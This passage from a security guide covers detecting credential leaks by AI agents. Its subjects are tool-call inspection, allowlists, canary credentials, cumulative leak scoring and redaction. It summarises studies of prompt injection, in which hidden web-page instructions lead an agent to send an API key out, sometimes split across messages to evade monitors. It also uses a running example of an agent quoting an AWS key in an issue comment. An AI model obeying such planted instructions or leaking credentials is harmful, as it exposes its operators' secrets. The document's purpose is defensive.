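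Such a loose pattern raises false alarms when a user asks for example code. Suppose the developer asks the deployment agent what a tool call looks like, and it answers with this:

```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "New York"}}
```

The text has the form of a call, but the harness doesn't run it. The detector can remove this false alarm by checking the tool name against the tool definitions in the same conversation, since the deployment agent has no weather tool. It can also check that the arguments fit the tool's format. But if the developer asks how `add_comment` works, a correct example call will pass both checks.

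Later traffic can show whether text that looks like a tool call really was one. If the harness executes a call, the next request to the provider usually contains the result, and the tool stream may contain a matching message. This evidence arrives too late to prevent a leak, so a match in ordinary text is a better reason to raise an alarm than to block. If the text also contains a credential, the inspector can block it for that reason without deciding whether it is a call.

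### Disclosed tool definitions

A detector on the provider stream can check whether an answer discloses tool definitions by searching the answer for several parts of each definition in the harness's requests.

Tool names are the easiest part of a tool call to search for, but some, such as `search`, are ordinary words that often appear in answers. A distinctive name such as `DATA_EXPORT_v2`, an example from the MCP specification, would rarely appear there by chance. The detector can require either one distinctive name or several common ones together.

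Checking for a tool's argument format helps catch answers that describe the tool without naming it. Suppose a shop's refund tool takes `order_id`, `amount_cents` and `manager_override`. An answer to a customer that contains all three has probably disclosed the format. A long run of words from a tool's description also strongly suggests disclosure, but the text won't match if the model paraphrases or translates it. For those answers, the operator could have a second language model compare the meaning, though this is slower and makes more errors.

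The operator can also add a random string with no function, such as `ref-7Q2XM9`, to each tool description as a marker. If a marker appears in an answer, the model has almost certainly copied the description that contains it. A missing marker proves little, because a model that summarises its tools will probably leave the marker out. Fixed markers are better than markers that change every session, because changing them would prevent clients and providers from reusing stored copies of the tool list. The specification asks servers to list tools in a consistent order to allow this reuse.

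A matched tool definition is a leak only if the reader has no right to see it. If an MCP server adjusts its tool list to the caller's authorisation, the operator can request the list that the reader would get. For example, if the agent has 40 tools and a customer's list includes 5 of them, the detector only needs to search for the other 35.

### Four checks on a call

After finding a call, the detector can check whether the operator permits the tool, whether the operator permits the destination, whether the arguments contain protected data, and whether untrusted content prompted the call. The deployment agent's four calls give these answers:

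| Call | Tool permitted? | Destination permitted? | Protected data in the arguments? | Prompted by untrusted content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file`, for the settings | Yes | Yes, a local file | No, only a path | No |
| `edit_file`, with the corrected settings | Yes | Yes, the same file | Yes | No |
| `run_command`, to start the script | Yes | AWS is, but the script may contact others | No | No |
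| `add_comment`, quoting the settings | Yes | Yes, the issue tracker | Yes | No |

The answers for `edit_file` and `add_comment` are the same, but only the comment leaks the key. To tell them apart, the detector has to combine the second and third checks and look up whether the operator's list of permitted flows allows this credential to go to this destination.

### Permitted tools

An operator can tell the model which tools it may use or have a proxy enforce the list. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared the two on 200 tasks designed to tempt an agent into using a forbidden tool. In one type of task, the user claimed to be the company's chief financial officer and told an analytics agent to issue a refund. With no guidance, the three models tested chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. When the instructions listed every permitted tool and prohibited the rest, the rates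 fell to 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Uppala's proxy hides forbidden tools from the model and checks each call again, as Tuskira's gateway does. The rate with the proxy was 0%, which follows from the design. The other rates are probably higher than an operator would see in practice, because Uppala deliberately chose difficult tasks and required the models to call a tool every time.

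In a second test, Uppala gave the models 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy and allowed them to decline to call a tool. Behind the proxy, Llama still called a tool for 71 of the requests. All of these tools were permitted, so the proxy let the calls through. This check also lets the deployment agent's leaking comment through, because the operator permits all four of the agent's tools.

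### Permitted destinations

A destination allowlist is a list of servers that the agent may contact, and the inspector refuses requests to any others. The inspector should compare the complete host name, because a partial comparison can accept an unrelated domain that contains a permitted name. If a server redirects the request to another address, the inspector has to check that address too.

The detector must first work out where the call sends data, which depends on the tool. A tool for web requests has the address in its arguments. With `add_comment`, the tool determines the server, and the argument `issue` only selects a page on it, so the operator has to record which server each tool contacts. With `run_command`, the command may contain an address, but if it runs a script, the connections the script makes are visible only on the network path.

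Suppose a page of documentation contains a hidden instruction to upload the settings file to an unfamiliar server, and the agent tries to do this with `run_command`. The allowlist stops the upload even if the file is compressed or contains no recognisable credential, because the decision depends only on the destination address.

Checking destinations against an allowlist can't show whether a comment leaks a credential. The issue tracker must be on the list so that the agent can report its work, and `add_comment` accepts any text. A comment that says "Fixed the region name" and one that contains an AWS key go to the same address through the same tool.

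Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, confirmed this limit on real MCP servers. Two controllers that checked every call against a list of permitted actions stopped a write to a file outside the list, but both let a script copy a secret to a permitted file and to a permitted web address.

The operator can remove free-text fields from tools that don't need them. For example, a tool that can only set an issue's status to "fixed" or "needs review" can't carry an access key. The detector still has to examine the text when people need written explanations.

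### Aegis: checking the arguments

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source program that examines a tool call's arguments before the harness executes the call. The program modifies the libraries an agent uses to communicate with its model. When the model's response contains a tool call, the modified library pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate gateway, which processes them in three stages.

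1. **Extraction.** The gateway collects every string in the arguments. In `{"issue":"412","fields":{"notes":[{"text":"..."}]}}`, a program that read only the top level would find `412` and miss the note. Aegis follows the structure down to 32 levels and collects up to 10,000 strings. If a call exceeds either limit, the gateway flags it as suspicious.
2. **Content scan.** The gateway compares the strings with 22 patterns in seven categories: database attacks, file paths that escape a permitted folder, shell attacks, prompt injection, sensitive files, data exfiltration and personal data. What the strings contain counts for more than the tool's name, so a dangerous call can't pass as harmless because its tool has a harmless name.
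3. **Policy check.** The gateway tests the call against rules that the operator has written, such as one that prohibits a database tool from changing data.

A call that violates a rule is blocked, a call that the scan rates as high risk waits up to five minutes for a person to allow or refuse it, and all other calls proceed. The agent can't do anything else while a call is waiting.

Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in tests by Yuan and colleagues. On 500 harmless calls it raised six false alarms (1.2%), all for ordinary database queries containing the word `OR`, which also appears in a common attack. Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds and delayed 99% of calls by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. It would therefore add less than a second to a task with 100 calls, which is little compared with the time the model needs.

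Yuan and colleagues selected the 48 attacks from published techniques, many of which Aegis's patterns also cover. The result therefore shows that the patterns work on the attacks they were meant for, which is a narrower claim than the "no tool call left unchecked" of the paper's title. The researchers acknowledge that new variants may get through.

The suite also includes only two data exfiltration attacks among its 48, while 22 are database attacks or prompt injections. A detector that missed 78% of exfiltration attempts would still stop both about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05). None of the 48 attacks belongs to the personal-data category, which contains Aegis's pattern for API keys.

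Aegis's exfiltration rule requires more than 5 KB of data and an outside web address. The deployment agent's comment is far shorter and contains no address, so the rule would not flag it. The API-key pattern might match the comment, but the paper doesn't print that pattern. If it matches AWS key IDs, it would also match the harmless `edit_file` call, and a person would have to review both.

The rule for sensitive files could be more useful because it covers `.env` files and might stop the agent's first call, `read_file` on `config/deploy.env`, before the key reaches the model provider. But the repair the developer asked for requires this file, so the operator would need to make an exception, which would let the key through.

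The false-alarm rate may not hold for coding agents either. The 500 harmless calls were database queries, file reads, API requests and text processing. One of the shell patterns matches `curl` or `wget` followed by a web address, which coding agents often use to download files. Like other checks in the harness, Aegis also can't monitor what a script does after it starts.

### Silent Egress: calls prompted by a web page

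*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studied tool calls triggered by untrusted content. The agent automatically fetched a preview of any web address in the user's message, as many chat programs do. The user asked only for a summary of a page, but hidden instructions in the page told the agent to send an API key from its context to the researchers' collection server.

The agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. Lan and colleagues varied the position of the instructions in the page, how the page reached the agent and how the agent was to send the data. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The agent sent a request to the collection server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). In 120 further runs with harmless pages, it never did.

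The final answer was harmless in 95% of the successful attacks, so an inspector that read only the answers would have missed about 400 of the 423 leaks.

Lan and colleagues then tried several defences on one combination, in which the unprotected agent always leaked. Each row in the table represents 30 runs.

| Defence | Agent attempted to send data | Data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
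| Hardened prompt: ignore instructions from web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened prompt and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as `api_key` | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist blocked all 30 attempts, while two-thirds of the attacks still succeeded against the hardened prompt. The allowlist's result follows from the set-up, since the collection server wasn't on the list. The test shows that the allowlist works against unlisted servers, but it didn't cover permitted destinations that accept free text. The filter for suspicious addresses had an easier test than it would in practice, because the address path that the paper gives for the attack contains "collect", one of the words the filter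 looks for.

The entropy filter had nothing to block, so its 0% result doesn't show whether it works. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids high-entropy values when such a filter is active, but they describe a filter on outgoing addresses and don't explain how information about it would reach the model. Their threshold was 4.0 bits per character. The key in the paper's case study, `SECRET_API_KEY_12345`, has an entropy of only 3.85, so the filter would have let it through. The word filter's result has a similar weakness to a lesser degree, because only seven of its 30 runs included attempts.

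The 88.1% success rate was measured under conditions that favoured the attacker. The key was already in the model's context, and the standing instructions contained little besides the format for tool calls. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Liu's tests of newer models give some evidence against this. Hidden instructions or altered documents reached GPT-6.1 Sol in 141 of 144 sessions, but it never attempted the attacker's goal. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without any protection, carried out the goal in four sessions. The two studies used different tasks and attacks, so they don't measure the same risk, but an operator shouldn't expect an 88% success rate against every model.

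Data that an agent spreads over several requests also weakens any check that examines each request separately.

### Provenance tracking

An inspector that reads a single tool call can't see why the model made it. Provenance tracking tries to address this by labelling data with its source and keeping the label as the data moves. Lan and colleagues propose, but didn't build or test, a design in which the harness marks everything from a web page as tainted, along with any tool argument that this content influenced. If a tainted argument is about to go into a network request, the software can block the call, record it or ask the user.

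It is hard to tell what influenced a tool call's argument. A model processes the developer's task, the settings file and the web page together, and its output doesn't show which of them led to the call. A cautious system would have to mark every call as tainted after the model reads one outside page. For a coding agent that reads documentation, this would soon include most of its calls.

An inspector can track exact copies more easily. When an `add_comment` call contains `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE`, the inspector can search the earlier conversation and find the same string in the result of `read_file` for `config/deploy.env`. This shows that the string came from the settings file, even if it matches no rule for detecting keys. The same search works for destinations. If an address first appears in a web page and not in the developer's task, the page may have prompted the request, although agents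 also follow links for good reasons. The method fails once the model rephrases or encodes what it read.

More thorough designs, three of which Liu summarises, change how the harness works. CaMeL derives the sequence of actions from the user's request alone, so that retrieved text can't alter it, and attaches restrictions to each value. Fides tracks labels for confidentiality and trustworthiness and enforces rules based on them. AgentFlow lets operators write rules about which paths data may take. All three have to control the agent while it runs, so a copy of the network traffic isn't enough to implement them.

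Liu tested simpler uses of labels on real MCP servers, with scripts in place of models. In one design, once the agent had read a labelled secret, it could not send anything outside for the rest of the session. In another, reading a secret returned only a reference to it, called a handle, and trusted software passed the secret to permitted recipients without showing it to the agent.

| Action | Permission for each call | Session limit | Handles |
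|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a secret to a permitted web address | Leaked | Stopped | Stopped |
| Send an unrelated note after reading the secret | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Copy the secret to a permitted private file | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Send a secret the agent already had in plain text | Leaked | Stopped | Leaked |
| Copy a secret with a missing or wrong label | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |

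The session limit stopped leaks but also blocked legitimate work. The deployment agent reads the settings file at the start of its task, so it could never post a comment, even a harmless one. Handles avoided this problem in Liu's tests, but they work only if the agent doesn't need to read the contents, and the deployment agent has to see the settings to correct the misspelt region. For this task, it would be better to label only the two halves of the AWS key and leave the rest of the file readable.

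All the designs failed when the label was missing or wrong, so somebody has to find and label the secrets first. If an operator relies on a scanner for this, any secrets the scanner misses will go unlabelled.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Another option is to switch off the features that can send data out instead of judging individual calls. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode does this in ChatGPT. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for business plans in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. The restrictions are deterministic, so they apply whether or not the model detects an attack.

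OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists what the setting restricts. ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so a hidden instruction can't make it contact an attacker's server by opening a page. It also can't fetch images from the web, so data can't be sent out in an image address. The setting disables deep research and agent mode, and stops code written in ChatGPT's Canvas editor from using the network and ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis.

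Hidden instructions can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and make its answers wrong. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the setting prevents all exfiltration, and neither page reports test results. The descriptions of the restrictions and their effect come from OpenAI itself.

The largest remaining gap is in connected apps. In company-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable them, and administrators have to choose which actions to permit. OpenAI's advice goes further than a list of trusted servers because it is also based on who can see the result of an action. OpenAI rates reading from a trusted app as lower risk than writing to one. It considers writing acceptable with caution if only trusted people can see the result, and advises against it if the audience is broad or unknown. By this standard, an administrator could permit `add_comment`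 on a private issue tracker but should disable it on a public one.

Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Developers control that access separately, with an allowlist of domains and a setting that limits the types of HTTP request.

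## Planting canary credentials and tracking leaks spread over many messages

Canary credentials can reveal leaks that happen later on a permitted recipient's computers, and a score that adds up over a whole conversation can reveal some leaks in which the agent sends out a credential a few characters at a time. The checks described so far examine messages as they leave the agent's environment, so they can't find the first kind of leak and often miss the second.

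### How a canary credential works

A canary credential, or honeytoken, is a fake credential that an operator plants where a thief or a careless agent might pick it up. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send it or log in with it, so either event suggests a leak.

An inspector can search the traffic for the canary's exact text, as it does for the organisation's real secrets. The operator generates the text at random, so it almost never appears by accident, and nobody has to check whether a match is a sample from a tutorial. Chauhan and Revankar tested a detector of this kind on single-message prompt injection attacks. It raised practically no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts and added only 2 milliseconds of delay, but it caught just 30% of the attacks. The search finds nothing if the agent leaks a different credential or encodes the canary in a way that the inspector can't reverse.

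The other signal is an attempt to use the canary. To detect one, the operator creates a working AWS key in an account that contains nothing of value and sets up an alert for any request signed with it. A thief has to contact AWS to use the key, so the alert arrives even if the inspector missed the leak, for example because the key left through an encrypted connection that the proxy couldn't read or from a computer that the operator doesn't control.

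hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, describes this signal at work on a group of honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract attackers. Over six days, six virtual machines on Google Cloud stole 53 canary AWS credentials from them. Within ten seconds of each theft, the thieves tried to use the key to run the cheapest model on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models. According to the post on ai.rud.is, the canaries belonged to a role whose policy denied every action. The thieves got nothing, but each refusal recorded which action they had attempted and on which model.

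A canary credential triggers an alert only when someone tries to use it. A thief who also took a real key may try that key first, and one who never uses the stolen credentials triggers no alert. The lack of an alert is therefore weak evidence that nothing has leaked.

### Where to put canaries

AppSec Labs' *Canary Credentials* recommends planting fake credentials that are connected to nothing, so that no legitimate program touches them. An agent is harder to keep away from them than an ordinary program is. If the operator adds a canary to `config/deploy.env`, the deployment agent reads it with the other settings, and every later request to the provider contains it. An inspector that raised an alarm whenever it found the canary would raise false alarms throughout a normal repair.

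The operator can still use that file if the inspector ignores the canary in requests to the provider and searches for it only in comments, commits and other messages to outside services. Or the operator can put the canary in a file that no task requires. If the canary then appears in a request to the provider, it shows that the agent has read a file it didn't need, before any tool sends the canary anywhere else.

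| Location of the canary | Normal work that touches it | Text that should raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| `config/deploy.env`, beside the real keys | The agent reads and rewrites the file, and the harness resends it | The canary in a message to any outside service except the provider |
| A separate settings file that no task needs | None, unless the agent searches the whole project | The canary anywhere in the traffic |
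| An environment variable on the gateway's machine | Programs inherit it but have no reason to send it | The canary in any outgoing connection |
| A test prompt that the operator sends to a provider | None | None on the way to the provider, since the operator sent it |

In all four cases, an attempt to use the canary should raise an alarm as well. That alarm doesn't always mean theft, because an agent that has seen the canary may try it if the real AWS key stops working. The operator can usually tell from the network address in AWS's log whether the attempt came from the agent's own machine. An attempt by the agent is still worth investigating, because the agent tried a credential that its task didn't give it.

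Each location needs its own canary, with a record of where each one went, so that an alert identifies the source of the leak. If ten projects share a canary, an alert shows that something leaked but not which project it leaked from.

AppSec Labs argues that canaries would have exposed the attack that compromised the scanner Trivy and LiteLLM. The altered versions of LiteLLM would probably have stolen a canary stored in a machine's environment variables. The malicious code encrypted its upload, so an alarm would probably have gone off only if the thieves tried to use the canary.

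### The Dragos experiment

Canaries can also test what happens to data after a model provider receives it. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports an experiment in which the security company Dragos put canaries in about two million AI prompts and found breaches at three providers. HD Moore, the company's chief research officer, led the work from July to November 2026.

Many of these providers sit behind a router, a service that accepts requests through one API and passes them to whichever company runs the chosen model. A prompt may go through several companies on the way. In the tests described in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), each prompt contained a unique web address and a set of fake credentials, including AWS keys for an empty account. Moore sent each secret in only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study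 finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. Any use of a planted secret therefore proved that someone had read that prompt, as Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes.

In the largest case, thieves took a couple of hundred AWS keys, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, citing the Dragos post. They tested some within hours, then made tens of thousands of API calls. UA.News says they looked for stored files and secrets, tried to activate AI models, and added their own user accounts to keep their access. The providers had rejected some of the stolen requests before running a model, which suggested to Moore that the thieves were copying data where requests entered the provider's systems.

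Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that the earliest breach dated from mid-July and that none of the three providers knew of the intrusions until Dragos contacted them. Their customers could not have found out from their own traffic either. Suppose the deployment agent's provider had been one of the three. The request containing `config/deploy.env` would have gone to the permitted address over a properly encrypted connection, and the operator's proxy would have recorded the same thing whether or not a thief was copying the request at the other end.

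Some of the leaks involved no break-in. Cybernews reports that several resellers on a marketplace for model access could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging features. Moore traced the leaks by sending identical requests to the same model through different resellers and noting which routes led to someone using the secrets.

The experiment also tested Zero Data Retention, a setting under which a provider should not routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. UA.News reports that systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret web addresses from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. For requests marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention, the share was about two-thirds. Requests sent through some American hosting companies that resold the laboratory's models had the same result. Techno-Science's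 *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes one case in which someone in China opened a link 24 days after Moore sent it.

An opened link is weaker evidence of theft than a used key. Automatic software follows links for many reasons, including security checks, so a visit shows only that some system had the address. Signing an AWS request with a key from a prompt takes deliberate effort. Still, a link opened 24 days later is hard to reconcile with a promise not to store the prompt.

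OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the findings showed no breach of the router itself. The company removed three providers and withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. OpenRouter is also adapting Moore's method for its own testing.

Three providers published explanations, which ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises:

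- **Together AI** said that an AI coding agent had exposed a repository credential on GitHub, which let an outsider download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
- **Phala** said that an attacker had compromised a server handling requests for a DeepSeek model in October and obtained application credentials.
- **Novita** said that a routing mistake had sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own API between May and November.

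ENTER.CO identifies these as the three that OpenRouter removed, but Network Security Magazine says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them. According to Together AI, a coding agent exposed a single credential, which made the prompts of unrelated customers readable.

These results don't show what share of AI providers leak conversations, and Techno-Science notes that the study doesn't show that all of them do. Dividing the couple of hundred stolen keys by the two million prompts wouldn't give a rate of theft either, because the experiment counted only secrets that somebody tried to use, and the thieves may have copied many more. Real customers' requests passed through the same compromised systems, and Cybernews reports that the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

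An operator can repeat the test on a small scale by occasionally sending each provider a prompt with its own canary. Keeping these test prompts separate from real work avoids confusing an agent with fake credentials.

### How many canaries to plant

If canaries lie among real credentials, a thief may take a real one and leave the canaries alone. Chauhan and Revankar give a formula for the chance of detecting a thief who takes one credential at random:

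*P*(detection) = *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

Here *m* is the number of real credentials the model can see, *k* is the number of canaries, and *β* is the share of leaked canaries that the text detector misses. The fraction *k*/(*m* + *k*) is the chance that the thief picks a canary. With three real credentials, nine canaries and a miss rate of 1%, the result is 9/12 × 0.99, or about 74%.

| Real credentials | Canaries | Chance of picking a canary | Chance of detection, with *β* = 0.01 |
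|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 9 | 75% | 74% |
| 3 | 27 | 90% | 89% |
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 89% |

Removing two of the three real credentials improves detection as much as tripling the number of canaries, and it leaves fewer credentials to steal. In the researchers' prototype, the software that runs the tools keeps the real credentials in a separate store, and the operator puts the canaries in the text that the model reads. If the model can see no real credentials, *m* is zero and the chance of detection rises to 99%.

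A thief who takes more than one credential is easier to catch. Someone who picks two of the twelve at random has a 3/12 × 2/11 = 4.5% chance of getting two real ones. Someone who takes the whole settings file is certain to get a canary.

The formula assumes that the thief can't tell canaries from real credentials. Chauhan and Revankar call this a simple modelling assumption, not a security theorem. The assumption fails if the thief can see anything that shows which credential works. In the deployment task, the script names the settings it reads, so anyone who can read the script can find the real AWS key. The chance of picking a canary then falls towards zero, however many the operator has planted. The researchers treat such clues as a mistake in the operator's setup, which the formula doesn't cover.

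The assumption also fails for accidental leaks. When an agent quotes a credential in a comment, it usually quotes the one it has been working with, not one chosen at random. Canaries in the settings file would expose the leak if the deployment agent pasted the whole file into the issue tracker, but not if it quoted only the line with the real key ID.

A canary can also look fake if it is made from a simple template, because its prefix, length, checksum or mix of characters may differ from those of real keys. The researchers therefore generated canaries from a statistical model of each credential format, which records how often one character follows another in real examples. To protect those real credentials, they added random noise to the counts, which limits how much any single credential can influence the model. The noise doesn't show that the canaries are convincing, so the researchers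 tested that separately, with methods such as checking formats and training a classifier to tell real credentials from fake ones.

The miss rate of 1% is also favourable. It matches a result from a small set of scenarios, in which the detector caught 99% of leaked canaries. But a canary detector caught only 6% of attacks that drew a secret out over many messages.

### Adding up small leaks

An agent can send a credential in pieces, perhaps one character per message, so no single message contains anything that looks like a key. The variant of the Silent Egress attack that divides data among several requests exploits this.

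An inspector given the organisation's secrets in advance can store the recent text sent to each destination, join it together and search the result for those secrets. This extends the overlap buffer used for streamed responses to several messages. It works only if the pieces of a secret stay in order with nothing between them. If a secret is split across two comments on an issue tracker, the comments normally contain other words that separate the pieces, so the search would miss it.

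Chauhan and Revankar tried to measure how much each answer reveals about the secret, whatever form it takes, and add up the amounts. They measure information in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the number of possible secrets. Their monitor works as follows:

1. After each answer, the monitor gives a trained scoring model the answer, the conversation so far, the real set of secrets and 16 other sets.
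2. The scoring model estimates how likely each of the 17 sets is to be the one behind the answer.
3. If the real set gets the probability *p*, the answer's score is log₂(17*p*) bits. An answer that reveals nothing leaves the real set at 1/17, which gives a score of zero.
4. The monitor adds the score to the conversation's total. In the main test, the limit was 10 bits. The monitor masks suspicious parts of an answer when the total reaches 90% of the limit, and blocks the answer when it reaches the limit.

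The highest possible score for one answer is log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits, which the monitor gives when the scoring model is certain. The next table shows how many equally revealing answers it takes to reach the limit.

| Probability given to the real secrets | Score per answer | Answers needed to reach 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1/17 (5.9%) | 0 bits | Never reaches it |
| 10% | 0.77 bits | 14 |
| 25% | 2.09 bits | 5 |
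| 50% | 3.09 bits | 4 |
| 100% | 4.09 bits | 3 |

The researchers tested the monitor on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns each. In each conversation, four to eight turns leaked a small part of the secret.

| Method | Conversations detected | Harmless content wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the secret's text | 0% | 0% |
| Canary detector | 6% | 0% |
| LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, on each turn | 12% | 4% |
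| Cumulative score | 90% | 0% |

The text search failed because no turn contained the whole secret. LlamaGuard classified each turn separately, so it could not connect one small leak with the next. The cumulative score detected 45 of the 50 conversations, typically around turn 9, after part of the secret had leaked.

The 90% result comes from only 50 conversations, so random variation alone gives a range of roughly 79% to 96%. The researchers also wrote the conversations themselves, which adds more uncertainty than the small sample does, and they describe the result as preliminary. The result supports the idea of keeping a running total, but an operator can't expect the same detection rate on real traffic.

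In the conversations the monitor missed, the leaks came early and the session ended before the total reached the limit. Each answer can add at most 4.09 bits, so the monitor can't block anything before the third answer, even if the first two reveal a lot. A lower limit would catch more short sessions but might block more harmless ones. The total resets to zero in each new conversation, so an attacker can avoid the limit by spreading the leak over several sessions, unless the operator stores the totals between them.

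A low score doesn't guarantee that little has leaked, because the method estimates a lower bound on the information in an answer. If the total is 6 bits, the true amount may be much larger. For example, the 16 variable characters of an AWS access key ID can contain up to 16 × log₂ 36, or about 83 bits, but an agent that printed the whole ID in one answer would raise the score by at most 4.09. The researchers leave such large leaks to their other detectors, and a format rule would easily find the key ID.

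The prototype also did not check tool-call arguments for credentials, which the researchers call a severe blind spot. It would not have scored the deployment agent's `add_comment` call. The paper recommends applying canary searches and cumulative scoring to the arguments before the harness executes a call. A proxy on the provider stream could do this because it receives both the arguments and the earlier conversation. However, the scoring model compares against the real secrets, so the proxy would have to hold them in readable form, whereas a search for fingerprints needs only hashes.

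The same study includes an activation probe, which checks the model's internal calculations for signs of credential access before the model writes an answer. Using the probe requires access to the model itself, not just its traffic.

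## Choosing between redacting, blocking and withholding the credential

When a detector matches a credential, the proxy or harness can record the match and let the message through, change the text, or stop the message. The operator can also keep the real credential away from the agent, so that a missed match does less harm.

### Five actions on the same comment

Suppose a gateway in front of the issue tracker's MCP server finds the AWS access key ID in the deployment agent's `add_comment` call. Under each of five actions, the tracker receives this text:

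```
Log only:                Fixed. AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID=AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE ...
Irreversible redaction:  Fixed. AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID=[REDACTED] ...
Reversible placeholder:  Fixed. AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID=<pl:AWS_ACCESS_KEY:9c41e07ab25d3f68> ...
Blocking with an error:  (nothing)
Human approval:          (nothing until a person decides)
```

| Action | What the agent learns | Can the task continue? | Remaining exposure at the tracker |
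|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | Nothing | Yes | Everyone who can read the issue can read the key ID |
| Irreversible redaction | Usually nothing, because the tracker reports success | Yes | Any credential that the detector missed |
| Reversible placeholder | Usually nothing | Yes | Any credential that the detector missed |
| Blocking with an error | That the gateway refused the comment, and why | Yes, if the agent writes a clean comment | None, unless the agent finds another route |
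| Human approval | Nothing until a person decides | After the decision | The key ID, if the person approves |

The model provider has the key in all five cases, because earlier requests contained it.

Logging alone is too slow to prevent a leak. Fiddler's *How To Prevent Coding Agent Credential Exposure in Production Pipelines* gives an invented example in which an agent writes an AWS key into code at 2:14 PM, the code reaches a shared repository by 2:16, and a scanner flags it at 3:02. Fiddler sells software that acts on the message itself, so it benefits from the comparison, but the order of events is realistic. Logging is still a sensible way to try out a new rule, and both Cloudflare and Google advise operators to start with it.

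A reversible placeholder lets the proxy put the credential back later. Waterwall's *Redaction Model* describes the format in the example, which consists of the credential's type and 16 hexadecimal characters from a keyed hash of its value. The hash key stays the same while the proxy is running, so each credential keeps the same placeholder during that time. The proxy has to store the original credentials, and anyone who obtains that store gets them. In an issue comment, a placeholder has no advantage over plain redaction because readers don't need the credential. Placeholders are more useful in traffic between the harness and the provider.

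Human approval works only if the call waits for an answer, as it does with Aegis. The Conduct guardrail in LiteLLM's list also has an "approval" verdict, but it rejects the request with an error. The operator also has to choose what happens if nobody answers, and refusing the call is safer. The approval screen can show the credential's type and destination without showing the credential.

### Why a credential differs from a name

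Vendors designed many of these filters for personal data. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* suggests masking for summaries of customer-service conversations, where a tag such as `{NAME}` replaces each name. The summary is still useful because the reader mainly needs to know what the customer wanted.

A credential works only if every character is right. If a proxy replaces an access token in a request with `[REDACTED]`, the server rejects the request. The operator therefore can't redact a credential from a message that needs it to authenticate.

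Redaction also has to remove every copy of a key. Removing half of the personal details from a document usually limits what a reader learns, but one remaining copy of a key is enough to use it. According to ai-tool-guard's *Output Filtering*, if an operator adds a pattern without the "global" flag, the filter replaces only the first match in each string. A settings file that contains the same key twice would still reveal it.

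Irreversible redaction can destroy a credential as well as hide it. The deployment agent corrects the region by rewriting the whole settings file. If the proxy replaced the key before the model read the file, the model would probably write this back:

```
AWS_REGION=us-east-1
AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID=[REDACTED]
```

The harness would then overwrite the real key on the developer's machine. The deployment script would fail when it contacted AWS, and the agent might look for a fault in the script.

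### The arguments for redaction and for blocking

Redaction lets the agent continue when the credential has nothing to do with its task. Suppose a deployment script fails and prints 200 lines of log, including one with an old access token. The agent needs the error message further down but not the token. Removing the token doesn't hinder the agent, but refusing the whole request would prevent it from finding the fault. Fiddler considers redaction the right default for most teams for this reason, and Superwise's *Secret & credential detection* describes a filter that redacts unless the operator chooses otherwise.

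The argument for blocking is that a credential in an unexpected place suggests the whole message is a mistake. PromptGate's *Secret Scanner* blocks by default because its developers think an AWS key in a prompt from a production project is almost certainly an accident that people should notice. They recommend redaction for personal scripts when the user knowingly asks the model about code that uses a credential.

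Blocking a message also protects any data in it that the detector doesn't recognise. The settings file in the NordLayer incident held production passwords as well as the GitLab token. A scanner that recognised only the token could redact it and still send the passwords, but blocking the message would stop both.

The difference can be large. Suppose a message contains three credentials and the scanner has an 80% chance of recognising each one. If the chances are independent:

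- Redaction removes all three with a probability of 0.8³, or about 51%.
- Blocking stops the message unless the scanner misses all three, so it succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%.

In practice, the chances of detecting each credential aren't independent, because a scanner that misses one database password will often miss another. One match is still enough for blocking, but redaction works only if the scanner finds every credential.

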